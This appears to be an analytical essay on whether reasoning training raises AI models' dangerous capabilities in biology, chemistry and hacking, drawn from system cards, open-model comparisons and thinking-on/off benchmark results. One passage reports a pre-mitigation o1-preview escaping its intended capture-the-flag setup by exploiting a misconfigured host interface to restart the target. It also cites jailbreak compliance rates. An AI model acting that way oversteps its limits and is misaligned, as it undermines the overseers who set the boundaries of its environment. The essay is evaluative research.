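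OpenAI also asked specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, to test whether a pre-mitigation version of o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios as Medium risk and 12 as Low. They found that the model was good at summarising published work but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new and workable threats.

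Both exercises provide some evidence about o1 but very little about the effect of reasoning, because no group did the same work with GPT-4o. The biologists might have reported faster searches with any capable chat model.

### Tasks with tools

Results were much weaker when the models had to act. OpenAI gave them three computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do: using the protein-structure program AlphaFold, finding a published genome sequence and ordering DNA. In OpenAI's own set-up, o1 found the sequence in 83% of runs but never completed either of the other tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an older chat model, placed the DNA order every time when it had a browser, and OpenAI judged it the most capable on these tasks.

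The results varied so much that they are hard to interpret. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview never found the sequence, but the released version found it every time, and it seems unlikely that safety training added that ability. OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over ten runs, but they include 83%, which ten runs can't produce. In January, a pre-mitigation o3-mini with a browser both found the sequence and placed the order in 92% of runs. After safety training it still found the sequence but never placed the order, which looks more like a refusal than a loss of skill.

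The hacking results were no better at first. With 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16% on the same tests. OpenAI attributed the gap mostly to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
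| o1-preview, September 2024 card | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, December 2024 card | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1, December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research without browsing, February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3, April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The two rows for o1-preview show how much scores depend on the test set-up. OpenAI changed its method between the cards and said the results differed "slightly", but o1-preview's collegiate score rose from 0% to 25%, a larger difference than any between o1-preview and o1. A score from one card is therefore a poor baseline for a score from another.

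When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at dividing a task into parts, judging which strategy would work and revising plans that failed. They still sometimes stuck with a failed strategy or executed a good idea badly. In one run, a bug had stopped the target machine from starting. The pre-mitigation o1-preview explored the test network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host computer, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. OpenAI had not intended this solution, and it reported that reasoning made such shortcuts more common.

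Poor tool use probably explains why better reasoning did not produce better scores. OpenAI says it had not trained o1-preview and o1-mini to run code or edit files with tools. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, though they made sensible plans and gave good advice to other models. METR later tested an early version of o1 on a broad set of computer tasks. In a basic agent program, o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. In a program adapted to o1 that chose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in the basic program. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as incorrect tool use.

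On this account, the o1 models had skills that the tests failed to bring out, and scores should rise once the models learn to use tools. Professional-level scores did rise, more than quadrupling between o1 and o3, and OpenAI credited better tool use and an ability to make use of long runs. Every model in the table is a reasoning model, so the switch from chat models can't by itself explain the increase. A long chain of thought may still have contributed, because a model that can use its tools has more information to reason about.

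With web access, deep research solved 70% of the professional tasks, up from 47% without it. But OpenAI found that in many runs the model had come across published solutions or hints. When it removed those runs, the success rate on a single attempt dropped from 56.8% to 39% on collegiate tasks and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. Both lower rates were within the margin of error of the model's performance without browsing. But on the virology questions, which nobody had published, browsing helped because the model found useful information.

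Longer tasks were still beyond o3. OpenAI built two cyber ranges, one modelled on a small online shop and an easier one with two machines. No model completed either range without help, or even with a rough plan of the attack. o3 and o4-mini usually succeeded when given part of the solution as working code. The rough plan helped them reach more intermediate goals, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding out which parts of the network mattered and in what order.

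Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 for OpenAI. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs saw some strategic planning, but the model sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and abandoned its whole approach.

### Could the tests rule out help for novices?

OpenAI concluded that o1-preview and o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". In September it supported this assessment with multiple-choice tests of protocol troubleshooting, cloning and tacit knowledge. Critics soon objected that these tests were not sufficient evidence for it.

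A test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA may well be easier than coaching a beginner at the bench, but the final o1-preview scored 81%, slightly above the experts' 79%. OpenAI gave no human score for the tacit-knowledge test in September. The median expert score it published in December was 57%, lower than any of the models' scores. The models fell well short of experts on the cloning questions, but those questions come from a test meant for research assistants to professional biologists, and a model could fail them and still be useful to someone attempting simpler work.

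OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do, since better prompts or tools could bring out more. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

The December card partly addressed the criticism by using the written version of ProtocolQA, on which o1 clearly did worse than the scientists who took it. This shows a weakness in troubleshooting, but it doesn't show that o1 is useless to a beginner, who could benefit from an adviser much less reliable than a scientist with a PhD. On BioLP-Bench, in the same card, o1 scored only a few points below the experts.

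OpenAI's argument was about manual skill, which written tests don't measure, so scores on these tests can neither prove nor refute it. The company called the multiple-choice questions an early indicator and was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its claim about novices was plausible, but it was a judgement about laboratory work rather than a finding from the tests.

OpenAI soon became less confident. In the o3-mini card, it now wrote that models "cannot yet replace" the hands-on skills. Less than a month later, it wrote in the deep research card that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known threats.

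### From Medium to High and Critical

OpenAI uses these judgements to decide when a model needs extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. A model is rated Medium in biology if it helps experts recreate a known threat, and High if it gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low, but it rated o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and deep research Medium. Deep research was also its first model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI noted, however, that the player in a capture-the-flag task knows a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker has to find one without being noticed.

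In April 2025 OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High in every category. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent, which combines web research with control of a browser and a terminal, as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution and says OpenAI lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The change in rating therefore does not mean that any model had been shown to reach the High threshold.

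By 2026 the ratings had risen further. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On biology and chemistry, Anthropic said in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These ratings cover a whole system, including its training, knowledge and tools, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from reasoning.

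### Whether reasoning caused the gains

In the system cards for o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI attributes the improvement to its reasoning models' ability to reason and use test-time compute. That may be right, but OpenAI doesn't support the claim with an experiment that varies only reasoning, and several other things changed between GPT-4o and the models that followed.

OpenAI trained the o1 models on data that included scientific literature, paywalled content and specialised archives, but it doesn't say how this data differed from GPT-4o's. A model trained on more laboratory papers could do better on BioLP-Bench without any extra reasoning at test time.

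Safety training changed too, and its effect on scores isn't consistent. After safety training, o1-preview scored about two points lower on the tacit-knowledge questions, while o3-mini scored five points higher on the written ProtocolQA. In the comparisons with human experts, the released models refused some stages so consistently that OpenAI published win rates only for the pre-mitigation versions.

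Tool training is a larger problem for the later cards. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the model learned to search, click, read files and use Python on new sets of browsing tasks, in the same reinforcement learning that taught it to reason about what it found. Nobody could tell from its final scores how much each kind of training contributed. For the hacking tests, OpenAI also adjusted settings and tools to get the best out of only one model, the pre-mitigation deep research model that had no browsing.

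OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 comes closer to a comparison in which only the amount of computation changes. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing* notes that the card also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same weights with parallel test-time compute. A difference between the two could not come from training data, so it would show what the extra computation adds. Since both models already reason, however, it would not show what reasoning adds to a chat model.

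The o1 cards contain one piece of indirect evidence for the effect of reasoning, in the scores of o1-mini. On SimpleQA, o1-mini got 7% right and GPT-4o 38%, so the smaller model had apparently stored far fewer facts. Yet it beat GPT-4o by 7 to 10 points on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, and judges preferred its answers to those of human experts for accuracy 67% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Greater general knowledge can't explain these results, so reasoning is a more likely cause. This inference is uncertain because SimpleQA mostly measures trivia, and o1-mini may still have known a good deal about laboratory methods.

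## Open models before and after reasoning training

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is loose because OpenAI says little about how it built either model. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a closer comparison. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text from a vast collection of documents, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. They then teach the base model to answer questions, and can turn it into a chat model, a reasoning model or one of each. When two models share a base, the reasoning model's better score is less likely to come from knowing more facts about viruses or server software. Outsiders can also run both models with the same settings.

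Two pairs of models in Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 study come close to a comparison of the same model before and after reasoning training. The first pair is DeepSeek-V3-0324, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model released two months later. The second is Alibaba's chat model Qwen-2.5-32B and its reasoning model QwQ-32B. In both pairs, the reasoning model was much better at finding faults in laboratory protocols but hardly better on questions about hazardous biology. It also solved more hacking exercises, though that result depends on only a few tasks.

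### How the lab ran its tests

The lab asked each model most questions only once. In biology and chemistry, it limited non-reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per answer, or roughly 3,000 words, and set no limit for reasoning models. The limit probably mattered little on multiple-choice questions, since a non-reasoning model seldom needs 3,000 words to pick an option.

A bigger weakness is that the lab never gave the chat models a comparable amount of computation in another form. It could, for example, have asked V3 each question 20 times and taken the most common answer. Without such a test, the scores show the combined effect of reasoning training and much longer answers, but not whether a long chain of thought is the best use of the extra computation.

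The lab describes its conditions as "low-elicitation", meaning it made little effort to get each model's best performance. It gave the models no tools in the biology tests, although four of the LAB-Bench parts it used are designed to be taken with tools.

### Large gains on protocols, small ones on biological knowledge

The table shows the main results for both pairs. PACEBench is a weighted score out of 100, and the other figures are the share of questions or tasks that each model got right.

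| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | 48.1% | 76.9% | 36.1% | 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench (written answer) | 11.4% | 20.9% | 8.0% | 21.6% |
| Cloning scenarios | 36.4% | 45.5% | 12.1% | 38.7% |
| WMDP, biology | 84.4% | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 77.2% | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.6% |
| Cybench | 10.0% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
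| PACEBench | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

R1 beat V3 by 29 points on ProtocolQA, and QwQ beat Qwen-2.5 by 21. On the biology part of WMDP, both gains were under 2 points. These results fit the theory that reasoning helps a model more with working through a faulty protocol than with recognising a fact in a list. The WMDP comparison is useful because OpenAI had not published WMDP results for the o1 models.

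The high starting scores on WMDP explain only part of the smaller gains there. R1 made 55% fewer mistakes than V3 on ProtocolQA but only 12% fewer on WMDP biology. QwQ made 33% fewer than Qwen-2.5 on ProtocolQA and 8% fewer on WMDP biology. However, some of the WMDP questions that the models still miss may have ambiguous or wrong answer keys, which reasoning can't fix.

Luck is also unlikely to explain the gains. If the lab used the same 108 ProtocolQA questions as OpenAI, R1 got 31 more of them right than V3, and QwQ got 23 more than Qwen-2.5. In percentage points, these gains are close to the 16 to 24 that OpenAI reported for o1-preview over GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, the open pairs gained 10 and 14 points, compared with 13 to 16 for the o1 models, but R1 and QwQ still scored little more than half as well as the human experts.

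Scores on the cloning questions also improved, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek and 27 for Qwen. The DeepSeek gain is only about three questions out of 33, so it could be chance, but the Qwen gain is less likely to be. The o1 models had gained nothing on these questions, possibly because of OpenAI's consensus scoring.

Part of QwQ's gain may come from guessing more often. LAB-Bench lets a model answer that it has insufficient information. On SuppQA, a set of questions about the supplements to scientific papers, Qwen-2.5 scored 1.2%, far below what guessing would give, so it probably chose that option most of the time. QwQ scored 17.1%. ProtocolQA offers the same option, and accuracy alone can't separate better troubleshooting from more guessing. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek, because V3 already scored 23.2% on SuppQA and R1 scored 31.7%, yet R1's ProtocolQA gain over V3 was larger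 than QwQ's gain.

A larger chat model can match some of QwQ's gain over Qwen-2.5-32B without reasoning training. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 18.2% on BioLP-Bench, three quarters of the way from Qwen-2.5-32B's score to QwQ's. On ProtocolQA it scored 39.8%, about a sixth of the way. BioLP-Bench may depend more on knowledge, and less on reasoning, than ProtocolQA does.

### Chemistry and toxicity

The results are less consistent on the chemistry part of WMDP, where QwQ gained 10 points and R1 gained 2. A 10-point gain on 408 questions is unlikely to be luck. Chemistry questions may involve more calculation than biology questions, which would favour reasoning. But then R1 should have gained more as well, unless V3 could already do most of the calculations. Qwen-2.5 also started much lower than V3, so it had more room to improve.

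The reasoning models gained 4 and 5 points on ChemBench's questions about toxicity and safety, and 3 and 8 points on predicting whether molecules are toxic. None of the chemistry tests required a model to plan a synthesis or work out why one had failed, so they provide no evidence about the skills that improved most in biology.

A test on whether proteins are toxic fits the theory less well. Shanghai AI Lab presents it as a test of domain knowledge, yet R1 scored 88.4% to V3's 66.7%, and QwQ scored 85.5% to Qwen-2.5's 76.7%. These gains are easier to explain if models can infer toxicity from other things they know about a protein than if each answer is an isolated fact. Models can similarly recall a fact by first recalling related ones.

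### Hacking exercises

R1 solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks, compared with 4 for V3, and QwQ solved 4, compared with 1 for Qwen-2.5. These figures come from the results table in the lab's chapter on hacking. The chapter's conclusion wrongly gives V3 25% and R1 7.5%, which would undermine its claim that reasoning models do better. Neither gain reaches two standard errors. Luck is less likely because both pairs improved, but the two gains total only nine tasks.

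QwQ may have improved on Qwen-2.5 because it was a far better programmer, scoring 90% on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench compared with 54% for Qwen-2.5. Knowledge of security doesn't explain the improvement, since QwQ averaged 81% on the lab's four sets of questions about computer security and operations, and Qwen-2.5 averaged 82%. General skill with tools doesn't explain it either, since QwQ scored 8.5% on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, and Qwen-2.5 scored 13.3%. For DeepSeek, tool use could explain much of the gain from V3 to R1, because R1 scored 50.3% on GAIA and V3 scored only 20.0%.

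The limit of 30 messages per Cybench run probably favours reasoning models because they can think more before each message. A chat model that works in small steps may run out of messages on a task it could otherwise have finished.

The models also had unrestricted internet access, so they could have looked up published solutions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked for this in its own Cybench runs. It found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, but none for R1, R1-0528 or QwQ. CAISI's runs were separate from the Shanghai study's, but the results make cheating an unlikely explanation for the gains in that study.

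Results on the more realistic PACEBench were weaker. R1 scored twice as high as V3, but QwQ and Qwen-2.5 both scored zero with up to five attempts at each task. In the longest scenario, R1 broke into the first part of the network but couldn't get from there to the next. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that models with reasoning "consistently" pose a higher risk in automated attacks. That conclusion is too strong, because QwQ scored zero and GPT-4o, a chat model, scored 16.7 compared with R1's 13.3.

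### What else changed within each pair

Alibaba built QwQ on Qwen-2.5, so the two models should have much the same stored knowledge. But they differ in training as well as answer length, so the study's tests of single models with thinking on and off are also needed.

The DeepSeek pair, V3-0324 and R1-0528, differs in more ways. DeepSeek built the original R1 on V3's base model but has since updated both models. According to the lab, R1-0528 also makes fewer factual errors and is better at calling tools than the original R1. V3-0324 reasons better than the first V3, which would make the gap between the pair smaller, while R1-0528's improved tool use would make it larger.

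Much of DeepSeek's gain on the hacking benchmark Cybench may have come from the update to R1 rather than from the switch to a reasoning model. In CAISI's tests, the original R1 scored 16.7% and the updated version, R1-0528, scored 35.5%, although both are reasoning models. That 19-point gain is larger than the 15 points between V3 and R1-0528 in the Shanghai study. R1-0528 scored about 30% lower in Shanghai's tests than in CAISI's. If the original R1's score had dropped by the same proportion, it would have been about 12% there, barely more than V3's. This is a rough estimate because the two studies used different test set-ups.

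Refusals of harmful biology requests also rose from 13% for V3 to 50% for R1, but fell from 33% for Qwen-2.5 to 18% for QwQ. These rates measure compliance with harmful requests, and there is little reason to think refusals affected answers to harmless questions such as those in ProtocolQA. R1's higher refusal rate may offer little protection. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

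### Government tests of later open models

Government institutes have continued to test open models, mostly to measure how far they trail the best closed ones. The table shows CAISI's results on Cybench and on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
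| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.5% | 65.6% |

The first five models are open. OpenAI's gpt-oss slightly beat Claude Opus 4 on Cybench but trailed it by more than 24 points on CVE-Bench, so the gap between the two models depends heavily on the test.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the subject. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96% for GPT-5.5. On 285 hard capture-the-flag hacking tasks, V4 scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is still much larger than on the science questions. Across all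 subjects, CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind closed models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) finds that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested specific skills with 70 tasks, allowing five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and V4 Pro by five. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

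However, the range of four to seven months understates V4 Pro's lag. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. AISI considers its simulated attacks weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are fewer of them.

A model that is a few months behind the leaders can still be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, on ExploitBench, which requires working exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

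These results matter for misuse because a developer cannot withdraw an open model, and users can remove its safeguards. The results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the institutes compared the open models with stronger closed ones rather than with chat models built on the same base model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger version as OpenAI had trained it and after further training to maximise its scores in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3 and three open models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

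Even the strengthened gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and only by one point. That test used multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, and Kimi K2, a chat model, did about as well on it. This matches OpenAI's earlier finding that o1-preview and GPT-4o were nearly level on the same kind of question. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help either.

The study also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a harder test of practical know-how. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not simply have memorised the answers. The scientists then described what happens when someone carries out a step incorrectly, such as breaking up a tissue sample. Both versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models but worse than the human experts. The comparison doesn't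 show whether gpt-oss beat the other open models because it reasoned better or because it knew more about laboratory work.

OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut and was about equally capable overall. A modest difference in biology data may therefore matter less than expected, which makes it a less likely explanation for o1's advantage over GPT-4o. This evidence is only suggestive because gpt-oss and o4-mini were trained separately. Wallace and colleagues also point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning.

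In hacking, no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, and no model could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag tasks. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

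### Whether distillation preserves the gain

Distillation means training one model on text written by another, usually a stronger one. If distillation passes on the benefits of reasoning, developers could give small, cheap models many of the same skills without repeating the original training.

Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this with gpt-oss, using successful hacking runs by a stronger OpenAI model, but gpt-oss's results did not improve. This is some evidence against easy gains in hacking, but gpt-oss could already reason, so the result doesn't show what a chat model would gain from the same treatment.

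The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the leading US models at writing exploits. This would make sense if a distilled model copies a stronger model's answers more easily than its ability to complete a difficult attack. The lag alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since Kimi K3 could also trail because of its size, training data or compute.

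## Biology and chemistry tests with reasoning switched on and off

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs differ in their training as well as in how long the models think, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Models with a thinking mode mostly avoid this problem, because the same model can answer each question with and without a long chain of thought. Shanghai AI Lab tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-3-32B and Qwen-3-8B this way, and its study is probably the cleanest published test of what thinking adds in biology and chemistry. Thinking made all three models better at multiple-choice troubleshooting but barely changed their scores on hazardous biology. In chemistry, other studies that varied the amount of reasoning found the largest gains on tasks that require working through a molecule's structure.

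### What the switch leaves unequal

A reasoning model still does some reasoning when thinking is switched off, so it is not equivalent to a chat model. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the GPQA science questions. With thinking on, it wrote about 7,450 tokens per answer and got 59% right. With thinking off, it wrote 1,365 tokens and got 48% right. Qwen2.5-7B, an older chat model of similar size, wrote 775 tokens and got 30% right. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left the space for its chain of thought empty but did some reasoning in the visible answer, using words such as "wait" where it changed course. A second model classified thinking-off answers from three Qwen3 models and found reasoning in at least 92% of them on every test.

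To see how much this matters, the researchers trained one base model in three ways: on long reasoning only, on direct answers only, and on a mixture with a switch. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning-only version scored 87% and the direct-only version 53%, a gap of 34 points. The version with a switch scored 86% with thinking on and 77% with thinking off, a gap of 9 points. On harder competition problems, the two gaps were closer: 24 points for the version with a switch and 31 points between the other two versions.

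Those are mathematics results from a small model, so the proportions may not carry over to biology, though the direction probably does. A model with thinking off is likely to do better than a comparable chat model. If so, the difference between its scores with thinking on and off will understate what reasoning adds to a chat model.

Other unequal conditions could exaggerate the difference. A developer may have put more work into one mode than the other. The lab's limit of 4,096 tokens for non-reasoning models presumably applied with thinking off. Few multiple-choice answers would probably reach that limit, since Qwen3-8B averaged 1,365 tokens on GPQA. Thinking also uses several times as much computation, and the lab again gave the non-thinking mode no extra attempts to compensate.

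### Protocols, cloning and hazardous knowledge

The table shows each model's score with thinking off, followed by its score with thinking on.

| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | 29.6% → 52.8% | 46.3% → 63.0% | 63.0% → 73.2% |
| BioLP-Bench (written answer) | 9.1% → 12.2% | 15.4% → 18.9% | 28.0% → 30.3% |
| Cloning scenarios | 24.2% → 21.2% | 21.2% → 24.2% | 39.4% → 45.5% |
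| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 32.3% → 40.2% | 36.3% → 39.9% | 47.3% → 57.2% |
| WMDP, biology | 77.0% → 78.6% | 82.9% → 83.4% | 86.3% → 87.1% |
| Protein toxicity | 47.1% → 84.7% | 80.4% → 86.4% | 72.5% → 86.7% |

On ProtocolQA, thinking removed 28% to 33% of each model's errors. On the biology part of WMDP, it removed only 3% to 7%. Because these figures are shares of errors rather than gains in score, the high starting scores on WMDP don't explain the difference. The theory predicted this pattern, and the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs showed it too.

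On BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the fault without a list, thinking removed only 3% or 4% of the errors. These gains are uncertain because they are only one to two times the standard errors, which would be about 1.5 to 2.3 points if the benchmark's 800 cases were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases come from a smaller number of protocols, and a model that misunderstands one protocol may fail on several cases at once.

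The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs gained 10 and 14 points on BioLP-Bench, far more than any model gained from turning thinking on. This suggests that most of the improvement in those pairs came from training whose benefits remain when thinking is off. Two Claude models show a similar pattern: Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% on BioLP-Bench with thinking off, 14 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. On ProtocolQA, the two models scored about the same with thinking off, at 64% and 63%. Anthropic's changes between the two models helped with finding errors in protocols much more than thinking did, but made almost no difference to ProtocolQA scores.

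The cloning results are too noisy to show whether thinking helps or hurts. With thinking on, Qwen-3-8B solved one fewer of the 33 tasks, Qwen-3-32B solved one more, and Claude solved two more. None of them showed the clear gain that the theory predicted, and neither did o1. Scores did rise by 4 to 10 points on SeqQA, which covers shorter sequence problems from everyday laboratory work, although the models had none of the software that its designers expected them to use.

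### How certain the ProtocolQA gain is

Claude's seemingly large gain on ProtocolQA comes from 11 questions, assuming the test had 108. It got 68 right with thinking off and 79 with thinking on. The lab doesn't say how many questions it used, and versions of the test differ (the one in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has 82). But all six scores in the table match whole numbers of questions out of 108, apart from a small rounding difference in one.

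If the 108 questions are a random sample and the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 108 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 108) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points. The gain of 10 points is then about 1.6 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to +23. On this evidence alone, thinking might not have helped Claude at all. The same calculation gives 2.5 standard errors for Qwen-3-32B and 3.6 for Qwen-3-8B, so luck is a much less likely explanation for their gains.

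Per-question results would sharpen the estimate because both runs used the same questions. Some protocols are easy and some are hard whether or not the model thinks, and comparing each question with itself removes that source of noise. Let *b* be the number of questions that Claude got right only with thinking on, and *c* the number it got right only with thinking off. The published totals show that *b* − *c* = 11, but they don't show either number. The standard error of the gain is

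√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of questions. If thinking fixed 11 answers and spoiled none, the standard error falls to about 3 points. A split that one-sided would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. If thinking fixed 31 answers and spoiled 20, the standard error is 6.5 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Both cases would appear in the lab's table as a rise from 63.0% to 73.2%.

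The lab also ran each question only once per mode, with settings that allow some randomness, so some of the answers that changed between modes might also have changed on a second run in the same mode. Running each question several times in each mode would show how many.

All three models improved, which is better evidence than Claude's result alone. Together they answered 54 more questions correctly out of 324, an average gain of 17 points. If the three comparisons were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 4 points. They are not fully independent, because every model was tested on the same questions, but the gain is large enough to remain convincing even if the true standard error is a good deal larger. The results are strong evidence that thinking helps models like these on ProtocolQA, but weaker evidence that it helped Claude by as much as 10 points.

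### Why multiple-choice troubleshooting gains more

OpenAI's results for o1 showed the same split between formats, with a larger gain on multiple-choice ProtocolQA than on the written version. One likely reason is that a reasoning model given a list of fixes can check whether each one would have prevented the bad result and reject those that don't fit. Without a list, the model has to come up with the right fault before it can check anything, and extra text helps little if it never does.

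ProtocolQA also describes what went wrong, so the model can reason backwards from the symptom. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to judge which of several departures from good practice would ruin the experiment. That requires knowing how much a step can vary before it fails, which is closer to tacit knowledge than to inference. The harmless departures may also distract a model that reasons for longer, as irrelevant details did in the tests by Gema and colleagues.

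Another possible explanation, for QwQ as well as Claude, is that thinking makes models less likely to reply that they have insufficient information. Claude's scores on other parts of LAB-Bench fit this. On questions about supplements to scientific papers, it scored 2.4% with thinking off and 7.3% with thinking on. Both scores are far below what guessing would give, so it was probably declining most of the questions. On questions about biological databases, its score rose from 15.4% to 26.9%. Some of its gain on ProtocolQA may therefore come from declining less often.

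This explanation doesn't fit Qwen-3-8B. With thinking on, its score on the supplement questions stayed at 7.3%, and its score on the database questions fell from 20.2% to 14.8%. These results don't suggest that it guessed more, yet it had the largest ProtocolQA gain of the three. It seems more likely that thinking helped this model eliminate wrong fixes. A direct test would give one model the same protocols in both formats, with thinking on and off.

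### Newer tests of protocols and images

Written protocol tests have become harder since the Shanghai study. On *BenchBench-Protocol*, where models have to adapt a published protocol to a scientist's needs, Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the available credit and eight other models earned between 34% and 47%. Benchling, the laboratory software company that built the test, ran every model at its highest reasoning setting. The results therefore can't show how much reasoning contributed, but they do show where models still fail at that setting. Benchling's impression from reading through failures, which is not quite a measurement, was that the models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse when a task called for tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

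Extra attempts also helped. When Benchling kept the best of ten answers to each task, Opus 5 gained about 40% of the credit it had missed, and the three GPT-5.6 models gained about 20%. But a grader with the scoring rubric chose the best answer. A scientist in the lab would have to choose without the rubric, and a novice would probably choose less well.

Troubleshooting can also involve photographs and gels, and many questions in the Virology Capabilities Test depend on an image. Higher effort may not help if the model misreads the image. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images and contains no biology, compared low and high effort on 200 questions. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by topic, rising from 40% to 100% on ten questions about driven pendulums and falling from 70% to 50% on ten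 about stress in a loaded material. Ten questions are too few to establish either change, but Gemini's overall fall is stronger evidence because it covers all 200. Higher effort may lower scores by drawing attention to more details of the image, including some that the model misreads and then reasons from.

### Chemical knowledge and toxicity

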